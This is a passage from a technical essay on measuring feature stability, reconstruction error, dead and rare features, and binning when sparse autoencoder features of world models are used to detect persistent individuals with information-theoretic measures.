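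Counting individuals is different because there is usually no separate score for choosing the dictionary size. If a small dictionary gives one individual and a large one gives four, the choice of size determines the count. A researcher who expected four would have reason to prefer the larger dictionary, and the measure would then add no support for that expectation. Using the measure itself to choose the size isn't safe either. A rule such as "choose the size with the highest autonomy per unit" would favor composed features like g, and a rule based on low leakage would favor slow splits.

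A better argument for letting the size vary is that some things are individuals at more than one level, such as an ant colony and its ants. A small dictionary might have one feature for the colony and a large one might have features for separate ants, and both counts could be right. If so, the features for separate ants should be able to be active at the same time and persist independently, whereas features for fragments of one ball are active at different times.

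Choosing one dictionary size seems acceptable if the reason for the choice does not depend on how many individuals are found. The question might concern objects of a known scale, or the researcher might first find the size that works in a simulation with known individuals and then keep it fixed. Without such a reason, an honest report gives the number of individuals at every size tested, for example one from 512 to 4,096 features and three from 8,192 upwards.

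## Retraining the dictionary to see which features return

An SAE starts training from random weights, so two SAEs of the same size trained on the same latent states can end up with different features. Cells in the Game of Life don't have this problem, because every run uses the same grid. If a measure detects a ball using one dictionary but nothing using another, the ball may be an artifact of the first dictionary. The obvious test is to train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, and count how many features return.

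### Counting reappearances

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 3,051 in the next. Researchers therefore compare directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, take each feature of one run and look for its most similar direction in each of N other runs. The feature's reappearance probability is the chance that a new run contains a match, and they estimate it as

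p_i = (number of the N runs with a direction whose cosine with d_i is at least 0.7) / N

A feature with a match in seven of the nine other runs scores 0.78. A feature counts as stable if it scores at least 0.95 and unstable if it scores at most 0.05.

Leask and colleagues used the same cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space almost never have a similarity that high. But a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched features can behave differently.

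Some studies use a stricter rule. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the features of two runs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They do this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count and a strict one, which makes its results easier to compare with other work.

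Three runs are enough to show that a dictionary is bad, but too few to show that a particular feature returns reliably. A feature that returns 80 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of appearing in both of the other two runs. With ten runs, it has only a 13 per cent chance of appearing in all nine others.

### How much of a dictionary returns

The lowest well-known share of returning features is 30 per cent, which Paulo and Belrose found when they trained two SAEs with 131,000 features each on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of the features were shared. They then trained seven more on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so a feature that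 is easy to describe won't necessarily return.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. On average, a feature had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. Roughly half of the features returned in nearly every run, while 8 to 10 per cent returned in almost none. With longer training, the share of these unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

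The mean reappearance probability is also the expected share of features with a match in one other run, so it measures much the same thing as the 30 and 42 per cent figures. The gap is probably due to Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule, the different layers and models, and, for Llama, the larger dictionary.

The limit on active features (k) can matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three limits. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64 per cent at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and only 3 per cent at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

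Peng and colleagues found that a higher k could bring back general features that narrower ones had displaced. Raising k may therefore reduce feature splitting while making the dictionary less reproducible, so a researcher choosing k has to check both at every setting.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the design of the SAE also makes a difference on the same layer of GPT-2. Their ReLU version penalizes the sum of the activations, and their JumpReLU version learns a separate threshold for each feature.

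| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |

ReLU is by far the most stable, but it leaves about 17 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 11 per cent for TopK at a similar sparsity.

A researcher can also build one dictionary from many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This approach suits measures that need a single fixed set of units, although the brief training made some of the chosen features less reproducible.

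### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict feature stability from a single run. They used six statistics for each feature, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. A classifier based on all six reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. An AUROC of 0.87 means that the classifier scores a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87 per cent of the time.

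The best single statistic, at 0.82, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to offer many alternative directions. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that get many features in every run.

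The classifier still needs training labels from several runs. One trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, but reached 0.77 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics. It may not transfer to a world model. Small world models hardly need the classifier, because retraining SAEs on small networks takes little compute.

### What the unstable features contain

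In GPT-2, reconstruction and next-word prediction depend mostly on the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next word from that reconstruction. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, at 0.18 per cent of positions compared with 0.44 per cent, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them to compensate. Even then, removing unstable features did little damage, while removing the smaller number of stable ones did much more.

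Repeating the dictionary training on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights produced almost no stable features, although automatic labelling still gave convincing descriptions for many of the features. A similar control would suit a world model, because individuals that appear just as reliably in an untrained network don't show that training created them.

The unstable features still have some structure. A classifier trained to recognize them by their directions in one run also recognized them in another, so they seem to occupy a similar region each time. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that each run recovers the same subspace but with different axes. They tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features returned almost every time and those in the plane about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly recognizable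 in every run.

The artificial example shows that this can happen, but the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the phrase "reproducible subspace" suggests. The unstable features have an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain, on average, about 60 per cent of the squared length of any direction. A subspace that large can't serve as the unit for a ball. The finding would help only if the subspace broke up into many small ones that each returned after retraining, which Gerasimov and colleagues haven't shown.

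Lim and colleagues argue against the idea that a feature might pass as stable because some direction in the same subspace happens to be within the threshold. They found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of a stable feature and its match, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Most stable features therefore seem to be the same feature after retraining. This doesn't conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation for the unstable features, which by definition have no good match to examine.

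### Evidence from vision

These three studies all concern language models, but the closest equivalents for images give similar results. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 features on the vision model DINOv2 four times each. After the best one-to-one pairing of features, the average cosine between runs was 0.54 for TopK and 0.71 for ReLU. They take a value of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features return and the rest are new, but an average can't establish this because every feature might have returned with a cosine of about 0.5.

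Their alternative builds each direction mostly as a weighted average of real latent vectors, and it raised the figure to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Some of that agreement may come from initialization, because their published code starts the dictionary from a fixed assignment of features to cluster centres of the data. Runs with the same centres therefore have the same starting point.

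*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random start and changes the encoder. A standard encoder computes the whole code in one pass, while the paper's method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse code for each vector separately. On the vision model CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features returned with an average cosine above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. The search makes training slower.

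Choi and colleagues also provide the best reason to care about stability. On artificial data with known features, methods whose runs agreed more with each other also recovered those features more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. This is a pattern across methods and settings, so it can't establish that any one feature is correct. If a small dictionary mixes some of the paddle into its ball feature, the same mixture may appear in every run.

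Stability also doesn't determine how finely a dictionary should divide things. The ReLU SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five reproducible features for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. A stable dictionary could likewise split a single ball into several parts, each with a feature that returns in every run.

No published study appears to have run this test on a world model's latent states. But Mai and colleagues trained SAEs on the future states that robot-control models predict, so the test is practical. A smaller share of features may well return in world models than in language models, because a dictionary can divide a continuous quantity such as position in many equally good ways.

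### Using a subspace as the unit

The earlier example, in which a persistent position z₁ and fresh noise z₂ span a plane, shows how using a subspace can help. Suppose one run finds the directions of z₁ and z₂, while another finds those axes rotated by 45 degrees. For simplicity, suppose also that activations can be negative.

| Unit | A* in the first run | A* in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.20 and 0 bits | 0.16 and 0.16 bits |
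| The whole plane | 1.20 bits | 1.20 bits |

The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so both features count as having returned under the usual test. Yet their autonomy is very different, so a match at 0.7 does not guarantee that a measure will give the same result. The measure does give the same result for the whole plane in both runs, because rotating the axes inside it loses no information.

Block-sparse featurizers learn such units directly, like the groups of Dalili and Mahdavi. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call each group a block and keep the k blocks with the longest activation vectors. The length of a block's activation vector indicates how strongly something is present, and the vector's coordinates give the state's position in the block's subspace. On artificial data made of known curves and surfaces, a single block reproduced 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's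 variance, compared with about 53 per cent for the best unit of a standard SAE.

Blocks are fairly stable but don't solve the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained ten versions from different seeds on 128 artificial features. Straight segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always got a block of their own. Other shapes had one block in some runs and two in others, each covering what the other missed. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent. But Jerpelea and Ananthram still found most features divided among several blocks in the real vision models DINOv3 and CLIP.

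Another option is to train an ordinary SAE and group its features afterwards. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), the groups can be recovered from the activations alone, at least on artificial data. Some evidence also suggests that groups return more reliably than their members. Choi and colleagues clustered the directions of each CLIP dictionary and compared the cluster centres between runs. A score of 1 means that two runs agree as well as two clusterings of the same dictionary. ConSDL scored 1 with 192 features per cluster, 0.94 with 12 and 0.88 with 3. However, a cluster of 192 features may be far too broad to represent one object.

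Labels can help gather an object into one group. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, use outlines of known objects to guide the training of blocks on DINOv3. The benefit extended to categories they left out of the guidance. For these, the best single group detected 66 per cent of image crops containing the object, compared with 59 per cent for blocks trained on the same labels with a simpler method. But the repeated runs shared starting weights and varied only the order of training, so those runs don't test dependence on the seed. The method also needs labels, as probes do.

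A larger unit no longer has a short list of states. A feature can be recorded as on or off, which gives four combinations over two successive steps. A block with three coordinates, each sorted into ten bins, has 1,000 states and a million combinations over the same two steps. The bins also depend on the axes, which differ from run to run, so the measure would lose the stability that the block provided. Recording only whether the length of the block's activation vector exceeds a threshold reduces the states to two, but it discards the position.

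Interventions also become harder to define. Switching on a block requires choosing a point in its subspace, instead of the one number that sets a feature, and many of those points may never occur in practice. Changing one coordinate isn't a clean alternative, because a coordinate along a rotated axis can change several physical quantities at once, as Zheng and colleagues explain.

Like a composed feature, a block can also merge unrelated things. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate one-dimensional features in a single block.

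I would therefore start with single features, and replace them with a group only where the group returns across seeds but its members don't. The group should also be small, because the whole latent space returns in every run too but doesn't help detect individuals.

### Comparing individuals instead of features

The most important question here is whether the same individual returns when the dictionary is retrained, and even a perfect choice between features and groups doesn't answer it. The same individual can return with different features. Suppose one run has a single feature for the frozen bit c and another splits it into f₁ and f₂, as in the earlier example. The activations of c and f₁ have a correlation of only 0.58, so comparing features would find no good match, even though both dictionaries contain the same individual.

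If an individual consists of four features that each return in 75 per cent of retraining runs, independently of one another, all four return in only 32 per cent of runs. A rule that required every feature to return would therefore reject most individuals made up of several features.

The comparison should therefore take place outside the dictionary, in the latent space or the simulated scene. No published procedure does this, but existing methods supply the steps:

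1. Keep the world model fixed and train about ten SAEs on its latent states, with the same settings and different seeds. Shuffle the training data differently for each one. Lim and colleagues used the same order every time, and they warn that this probably makes runs easier to match.
2. Find individuals separately in each dictionary, with the same grouping rule, measure and thresholds, on the same new recordings.
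3. Express each individual in terms that don't depend on the dictionary. In latent space, this is the sum of its features' contributions at each step, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ and so on. In the scene, it is the set of places and times that the individual affects.
4. Pair the individuals of different runs by how well these descriptions agree, and allow each individual only one partner per run.
5. Report the share of runs in which each individual returns, along with the number of individuals in every run.

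The method of Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, suits the third step. They trained SAEs on neural networks that solve physical equations, such as the heat equation. To locate a feature's effect, they subtract its contribution from the network's hidden state,

h_new = h − α z_k d_k

where z_k is the activation, d_k the direction and α the strength of the change. They then look at where the network's solution changes. For a world model with a decoder, a researcher could subtract the contributions of a whole individual and see which parts of the predicted image change. The edit acts on the original latent state, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't enter the result. For a model without a decoder, the patches where the features are active would give a rougher location.

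Suppose an individual in one run affects 400 combinations of patch and time step, an individual in another run affects 380, and they share 350. The overlap is 350 out of 430, or 81 per cent. A high overlap is good evidence that the two match only if they are small and move. Two individuals that both cover the entire screen overlap perfectly, and so do two different properties of one ball. Comparing each individual with a partner from a different recording gives a baseline for accidental overlap, and comparing the latent contributions helps separate things that share a location.

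Agreement in location also doesn't show that two individuals do the same thing in the model. A stronger test is to remove each one from its own run's version of the same latent state, let the world model continue, and compare the predictions. If both individuals are the ball, it should disappear from both predictions, and whatever it would have hit should stay undisturbed.

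## Accounting for reconstruction error, dead features and rare features

The cells of a cellular automaton make up its entire state. Anyone who knows every cell and the rule can work out the next step, because nothing else exists that could affect it. SAE features make up only part of a latent state. A latent vector x divides exactly into

x = x̂ + r

where x̂ is the reconstruction and r, the remainder, is the reconstruction error. The world model's dynamics act on the whole of x, so the remainder can affect the next activations. Retraining doesn't solve this, because a dictionary whose features all return may leave out the same things every time.

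### A hidden bit

Suppose a world consists of two bits, y and w. They start as independent fair coin flips and swap values at every step. The dictionary has a feature for y, but w is in the remainder.

The next value of y is the present value of w, which is independent of the present value of y, so {y} has an A* of 0. The pair {y, w} has an A* of 2 bits and an nC of 0, because its present state determines its next one and nothing enters from outside. Leaving out w therefore makes y look like noise, even though y is half of a perfect individual.

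Non-closure ought to reveal the problem. If the surroundings include w, {y} has an nC of 1 bit. But if the researcher treats the other features as the whole of the surroundings, w never enters the calculation and nC comes out as 0. The history of y still reveals the hidden bit. After two swaps, y has its old value back, so

I(y_{t+1}; y_{t−1} | y_t) = 1 bit

For real noise, such as the bit b in the toy world, this quantity is 0.

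A dictionary can reconstruct a latent vector well and still omit information. Suppose the vector is (y, 0.1w), where y and w are bits that each equal −1 or 1. The second coordinate accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance, so a dictionary that reproduces the first coordinate perfectly and omits the second explains 99 per cent. But it loses w, which is half of the information and determines how y changes next. The patch dictionaries that orikabeli trained on LeWM explained a similar share of the variance, which leaves enough unexplained variance to encode a ball's velocity.

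### The size and structure of the remainder

Most published dictionaries leave much more of the variance unexplained than that. The video and image dictionaries of Li and colleagues explained between 59 and 94 per cent of it, with 67 per cent for V-JEPA2 and about 80 per cent for DINOv2. The standard dictionary of Dokme and Vishwanath explained less than half for DINOv2 on the same collection of clips, so the figure seems to depend heavily on how researchers train the SAE and calculate the score.

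Leask and colleagues concluded from the new features in their larger dictionaries that part of a small dictionary's reconstruction error is information it lacks altogether. But a larger dictionary may not remove the rest. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE errors for three language models. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original vector. It explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. A similar linear fit explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length. Random noise would not be predictable in this way, and Engels and colleagues take the result to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

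Nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction error that the linear map can't predict. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active features stayed the same. A slower and more thorough search for the sparse code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same text. If world models are similar, the error may be largest in the same situations, perhaps collisions, whatever the dictionary size, and repeating an analysis at several sizes wouldn't correct for it.

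Reconstruction error also affects the network's output. When Engels and colleagues replaced the original vector with its reconstruction, next-word prediction got worse, and the linear and nonlinear errors contributed roughly in proportion to their sizes. They also cite Wes Gurnee's earlier finding that such a replacement harms prediction more than a random change of the same length. Later tests found no such gap when the change pointed along the difference between two real vectors, which is the fairer comparison. These results concern a single prediction, but a world model feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so a small omission can grow over many steps.

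### Testing for missing state

The history of y is a special case of the check that Krakauer and colleagues describe in their preprint. Leakage divides exactly into two parts:

nC = I(S_{t+1}; S_{t−1} | S_t) + I(S_{t+1}; E_t | S_t, S_{t−1})

The first part is the leakage detectable from the set's own past, and the second is the rest. In the swap example, the first part is 1 bit and the second is 0. If w were instead a fresh coin toss at every step, which y then copied, the first part would be 0 and the second 1 bit, so the check would detect no leakage.

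The equation holds only if S and E together include everything that affects the next step. The check never exceeds the true nC, so if it exceeds the nC calculated from features alone, the features leave out part of the state. This happens for y, where the check gives 1 bit and the calculation from features gives 0.

One step of history isn't always enough for the check above. If three bits pass their values around a ring, each bit gets its old value back after three steps, but the check gives 0. Looking one step further back, while conditioning on the two most recent values, gives 1 bit. The preprint extends the check to longer histories in this way. It also shows that adding units to a set can raise or lower the result, so a low value for a few features doesn't rule out a high value when more of the dictionary is included.

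A biologist who has failed to measure something usually has only its indirect traces to go on. With a world model, the researcher has both x and x̂ and can simply subtract. This allows a more direct test:

1. Run the world model on its own predictions, so that each latent state depends only on the previous one, the action and any random draw. If new images arrived at each step, older features could also help by supplying information that the latent state itself had lost.
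2. Train one network to predict the next activations from the present activations and the action, and a second that also receives the previous activations and action. If the second does better on new runs, the features are missing part of the state.
3. Train a third network that receives the present activations, the action and the remainder. Its advantage over the first estimates what the remainder contributes, whether or not the past reveals it.
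4. Replace x with x̂ at one step, let the model continue, and compare the later activations with those of the undisturbed run. Repeat this with a disturbance of the same length along the difference between two real latent vectors.

The networks should receive the continuous activations, because binning them can make the past informative even when nothing is missing. Results are also worth recording separately for each feature, since a feature for a ball's position might depend heavily on the remainder while one for its colour is unaffected.

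### Features with a hidden cause in common

A hidden part of the state can also make unconnected things look integrated. Suppose each gust of wind reaches one tree and, a step later, another. At each step, a new gust arrives with probability 1/2, independently of earlier gusts. The dictionary has features f₁ and f₂ for the swaying of the first and second tree, but the wind is in the remainder.

The next value of f₂ always equals the current value of f₁, and neither feature predicts its own next value. The whole-minus-parts version of Φ is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, as if the trees formed a single system, although neither tree affects the other.

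The missing-state check fails here. Since f₁ is a fresh coin toss and f₂ repeats f₁'s previous value, the pair's past adds nothing to its present, and the check gives 0. A network that also receives the remainder does better, because it can predict f₁ from the wind. But its predictions can't establish whether the first tree moves the second, since in every recording the first tree sways exactly when a gust is on its way to the second. The researcher can settle this by subtracting the contribution of f₁ from the latent vector and leaving the remainder alone. The second tree should still sway.

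### Keeping the remainder as a unit

The features and the remainder r together determine x exactly, so adding r as one more unit makes the description complete. In the swap example, this unit is w, and the pair has its full 2 bits of autonomy again.

The reconstruction error r has as many coordinates as x and mixes everything the dictionary missed across the scene. If r contains the velocities of both a ball and a paddle, adding it to the ball's features raises their autonomy and lowers their leakage. Adding it to the paddle's features does the same, so a search for individuals would include r in both and might merge the ball and paddle into one.

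TopK selection makes this worse. In the earlier example, when the third feature replaced the second, the omitted part changed from 1d₃ to 1.4d₂. When a feature flickers off, its contribution moves into the remainder r, so r will appear to exchange information with every flickering feature.

It seems safer to always keep r in the surroundings and out of candidate sets. Its influence then counts towards nC, but it can't join two individuals into one. However, an individual that is partly in r can never be closed. In the swap example, {y} would have an nC of 1 bit, and no feature could reduce it. That seems right for a dictionary that doesn't contain the whole individual.

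The researcher also has to compress r before estimating probabilities. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a few dense directions to the SAE alongside its sparse features. These could capture much of the linear error and serve as a compact extra unit. But the nonlinear error would remain, and any summary of r may discard the one coordinate that matters.

### Dead features

A dictionary can also contain dead features, which never fire and so represent nothing. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these features tend to stay dead because training adjusts a feature's encoder weights only through its activations. One remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features to reproduce the reconstruction error. Another is to reset them periodically to directions where the reconstruction is poor.

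In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), an auxiliary loss kept dead features to 3 or fewer out of 16,384 at every recorded checkpoint. By contrast, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), He, Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,024 features on a network that plays the board game Othello, and about three quarters of the features in each were dead.

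| Dictionary | Criterion | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Never active on 50,000 inputs | About 75% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens | 2.7% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 128 | Same | 10.6% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Same | 78.6% |
| Li and colleagues, V-JEPA2 | Never active on held-out natural video | 0.1% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | Not selected in the last 10 million activations | At most 0.02% |
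| Dokme and Vishwanath, standard SAE | Dead | None |

Lim and colleagues' criterion includes features that fire occasionally. They counted 0.17, 1.4 and 69.3 per cent of the features as completely dead at the three settings.

The number of dead features is a poor guide to reconstruction error. The dictionaries of He and colleagues reconstructed the network's vectors almost perfectly using only a quarter of their features, while Dokme and Vishwanath's standard DINOv2 dictionary had no dead features but left more than half of the variance unexplained.

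There is also no simple rule about sparsity. He and colleagues suspect that their sparsity penalty was too weak, which fits the rise that Lim and colleagues found as k increased. Lim and colleagues' vectors have only 512 coordinates, so with 256 active features, the same few features may account for nearly all of the reconstruction. But *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), a study of SAEs trained on a weather-forecasting network, reports that dead features took much longer to revive in sparser dictionaries, especially when many features were dead.

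Adding dead features to a set doesn't change A* or nC, because a constant has an entropy of 0. It does change scores that depend on the size of the set. If a researcher divides A* by the number of units, the frozen bit a scores 1 on its own and 0.25 together with three dead features. The problem is worse for a version of Φ that searches for the weakest cut. Separating a dead feature from the rest loses no predictive information, so any set that includes one scores at most 0, however integrated the rest is.

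Interventions can turn on a dead feature even though it never activates in the data. Each dead feature therefore doubles the number of combinations that a researcher must test for φ_s. In half of those combinations the dead feature is on, which adds a direction that the encoder never used to the latent vector. The world model will probably respond, as it would to any large enough change in that vector, and the response may look like the influence of a real unit.

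Which features are silent depends on the recordings, so a researcher should delete only those that never fire on the SAE's own training data. In Li and colleagues' V-JEPA2 dictionary, 8,183 of the 8,192 features fired on natural video, but only 2,783 varied enough on simple videos of a moving ball to be tested. For one TimeSformer dictionary, the number fell from 5,536 to 93. Features that are silent only in the test recordings may still link other features, so they should stay available for interventions but not count towards the size of a set.

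### Rare features

A feature that fires occasionally does carry information, but not much. If a researcher records a feature as on or off and it fires 0.18 per cent of the time, like the unstable GPT-2 features of Gerasimov and colleagues, its entropy is

h(0.0018) ≈ 0.019 bits

Autonomy can't exceed entropy, so this is also its maximum A*. Suppose a comet is present throughout one run in 556 and absent from the rest. Its feature is perfectly persistent and leaks nothing, but has an A* of only 0.019 bits. The flickering feature considered earlier has an A* of 0.21 bits, eleven times as much, and one of the two random fragments of the frozen bit c has 0.07 bits. Ranking features by bits would place both damaged features above the comet's.

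Recording how strongly the feature fires hardly raises the limit. Distinguishing ten equally common activation levels adds 0.0018 × log₂ 10, or about 0.006 bits.

Pairing features with places makes common things rare as well. If a ball is always on the screen and equally likely to be in any of 256 patches, each "ball feature at patch" unit is on 0.39 per cent of the time and has an entropy of only 0.037 bits, although the ball's position has an entropy of 8 bits. Features for a static background, which vary between runs but stay fixed within each one, don't have this problem, so they may easily fill the top of the list.

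### Normalising the scores

Dividing by entropy makes rare and common features comparable. The uncertainty about a set's next state has three parts:

H(S′) = A* + nC + H(S′|S,E)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains given the set and its surroundings. Dividing each term by H(S′) gives shares that add up to 1.

| Set | A* share | nC share | Unpredictable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comet's feature | 100% | 0% | 0% |
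| The flickering feature | 23% | 30% | 47% |
| One of two random fragments of c | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| {y}, with w in the surroundings | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| {y}, with w left out | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The comet now comes first. The last two rows show why the surroundings must include the remainder. Without it, the influence of hidden state looks like randomness.

Unlike plain A*, the normalised score penalises irrelevant units. Adding the noise bit b to the frozen bit a lowers the A* share from 100 to 68 per cent. But adding the unrelated frozen bit c to a leaves the share at 100 per cent, so the two still merge. The score also penalises unpredictable behaviour. An animal that moves in unexpected ways has a lower share than a rock, although the animal may carry many more bits of information into its future.

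Shares are also less reliable for rare features. In a recording of 100,000 frames, a feature that fires in 0.18 per cent of them fires 180 times. Those 180 frames might all come from a single uninterrupted appearance, which would give a share close to 100 per cent from one event. Requiring a minimum number of separate appearances would exclude this feature, but the minimum of 100 firings that Lim and colleagues use would not. A dead feature never fires, so its share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

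A researcher can instead change the data so that runs with the comet make up half of the sample. The comet's feature then has an entropy of 1 bit and needs no normalising. But this also changes the probabilities of everything that tends to appear with a comet. If comets appear only at night, features for stars and darkness will become more closely correlated with the comet than in the original recordings, and a measure of integration may group them with it. The researcher can avoid this by intervening directly on the comet's feature, switching it on in daytime scenes too. However, the world model may never have learned what a comet does in daytime.

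## Turning features into variables and estimating the measure

Unlike a cell, a feature has no fixed list of states, and changing its activation often changes other features too. Researchers therefore have to decide how to record and set features, and a poor choice can create or destroy as much information as a real individual carries.

### On or off, bins or magnitudes

The simplest option is to record only whether a feature is active. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) does this to calculate how much a feature's firing reveals about which of two datasets an input came from. On/off values keep the tables of probabilities small, but they lose information. The persistent position z₁ from the earlier example, whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9, shows how much:

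| What the researcher records | A* of z₁ | Combinations for five such units at two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below the median | 0.41 bits | 1,024 |
| One of four equally full bins | 0.78 bits | 1,048,576 |
| The exact value | 1.20 bits | Unlimited |

Fine-grained magnitudes are impractical for any method that counts combinations. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) allows 7 bits, or 128 levels, for each active value. Including "off", a single feature has 129 states and therefore 16,641 combinations over two steps.

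Equally full bins also don't suit sparse features. If a feature is off 99 per cent of the time, the boundaries of four equally full bins all fall at zero. Keeping one state for "off" and dividing the positive values into two or three bins works better. Any binning can still make earlier values informative even when nothing is missing from the latent state, a drawback that Barrett and Mediano describe.

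On/off coding would lose little information if features were already nearly two-valued. The best evidence that some are comes from Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*. They trained an SAE with 512 features on a network that encodes and reconstructs 3D shapes. Most features recorded position, and each of these was active at points within certain bands along an axis and inactive elsewhere. When Miao and colleagues gradually removed a feature, parts of the shape vanished and reappeared somewhere else instead of sliding across. They repeated this 848,000 times on 53,000 shapes. The reconstruction error typically stayed low at first, rose quickly over a short interval and then levelled off. The rise was sharper for features with a larger effect, and for those it usually came when about half of the activation was gone.

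These results describe how the network responds to a feature, not the values the feature takes. The stripes may also come partly from the SAE. It allowed only eight active features per vector on average, and a limit this strict can split a continuous position, as it did in the circle example. The network was a shape encoder with no dynamics, so it's unclear whether a world model would behave similarly.

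A researcher could instead train a dictionary whose activations can only be 0 or 1. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried this on small language models in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, mostly with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The binary versions were less accurate than the continuous ones. Some of their features also fired extremely often, in one case on more than half of all words and word fragments, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10 per cent. These features were hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these features hold the information that weak activations would otherwise carry.

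Training an ordinary SAE and applying a threshold afterwards therefore seems better, since this leaves the dictionary unchanged. The threshold should probably be above zero. One continuous feature that Quirke and colleagues examined responded to documentation inside Python code over the top 70% of its range, but its weaker activations came from many kinds of text. Half of a feature's typical activation is a reasonable starting point, given where Miao and colleagues found the jump. For features that record position, using a few bins is worth the extra data it requires, because activation sizes in LpWM indicated position better than the set of active coordinates did.

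### Dependence created by TopK

A TopK encoder allows exactly k features to fire, apart from rare cases where fewer than k are positive. Anyone who knows the on/off values of all the other features can therefore work out the last one. If k − 1 of the others are on, it must be on, and if k of them are on, it must be off. With 64 active features out of 8,192, all firing equally often, each has an entropy of

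h(64/8192) ≈ 0.066 bits

and the other features determine all of it. This is true even if the things they represent are completely independent.

If every choice of 64 features is equally likely, the effect creates only about 0.00000001 bits of mutual information between two given features and about 4.3 bits of dependence across the whole dictionary. It should therefore have little influence on small sets when thousands of features have similar chances of being selected, but it can matter more when a few strong features are candidates for the last places.

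Suppose that k = 1 and a scene contains a street light and a fire. The light's brightness is a random number between 0 and 1, chosen at the start of each run and then constant. The fire's brightness is a new random number between 0 and 1 at every step, so it is pure noise. Whichever is brighter gets the only active feature. In runs with a dim street light, the fire's feature is on most of the time, and in runs with a bright one it is mostly off. Two successive values of the fire's feature agree two thirds of the time, so

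A* = 1 − h(1/3) ≈ 0.08 bits

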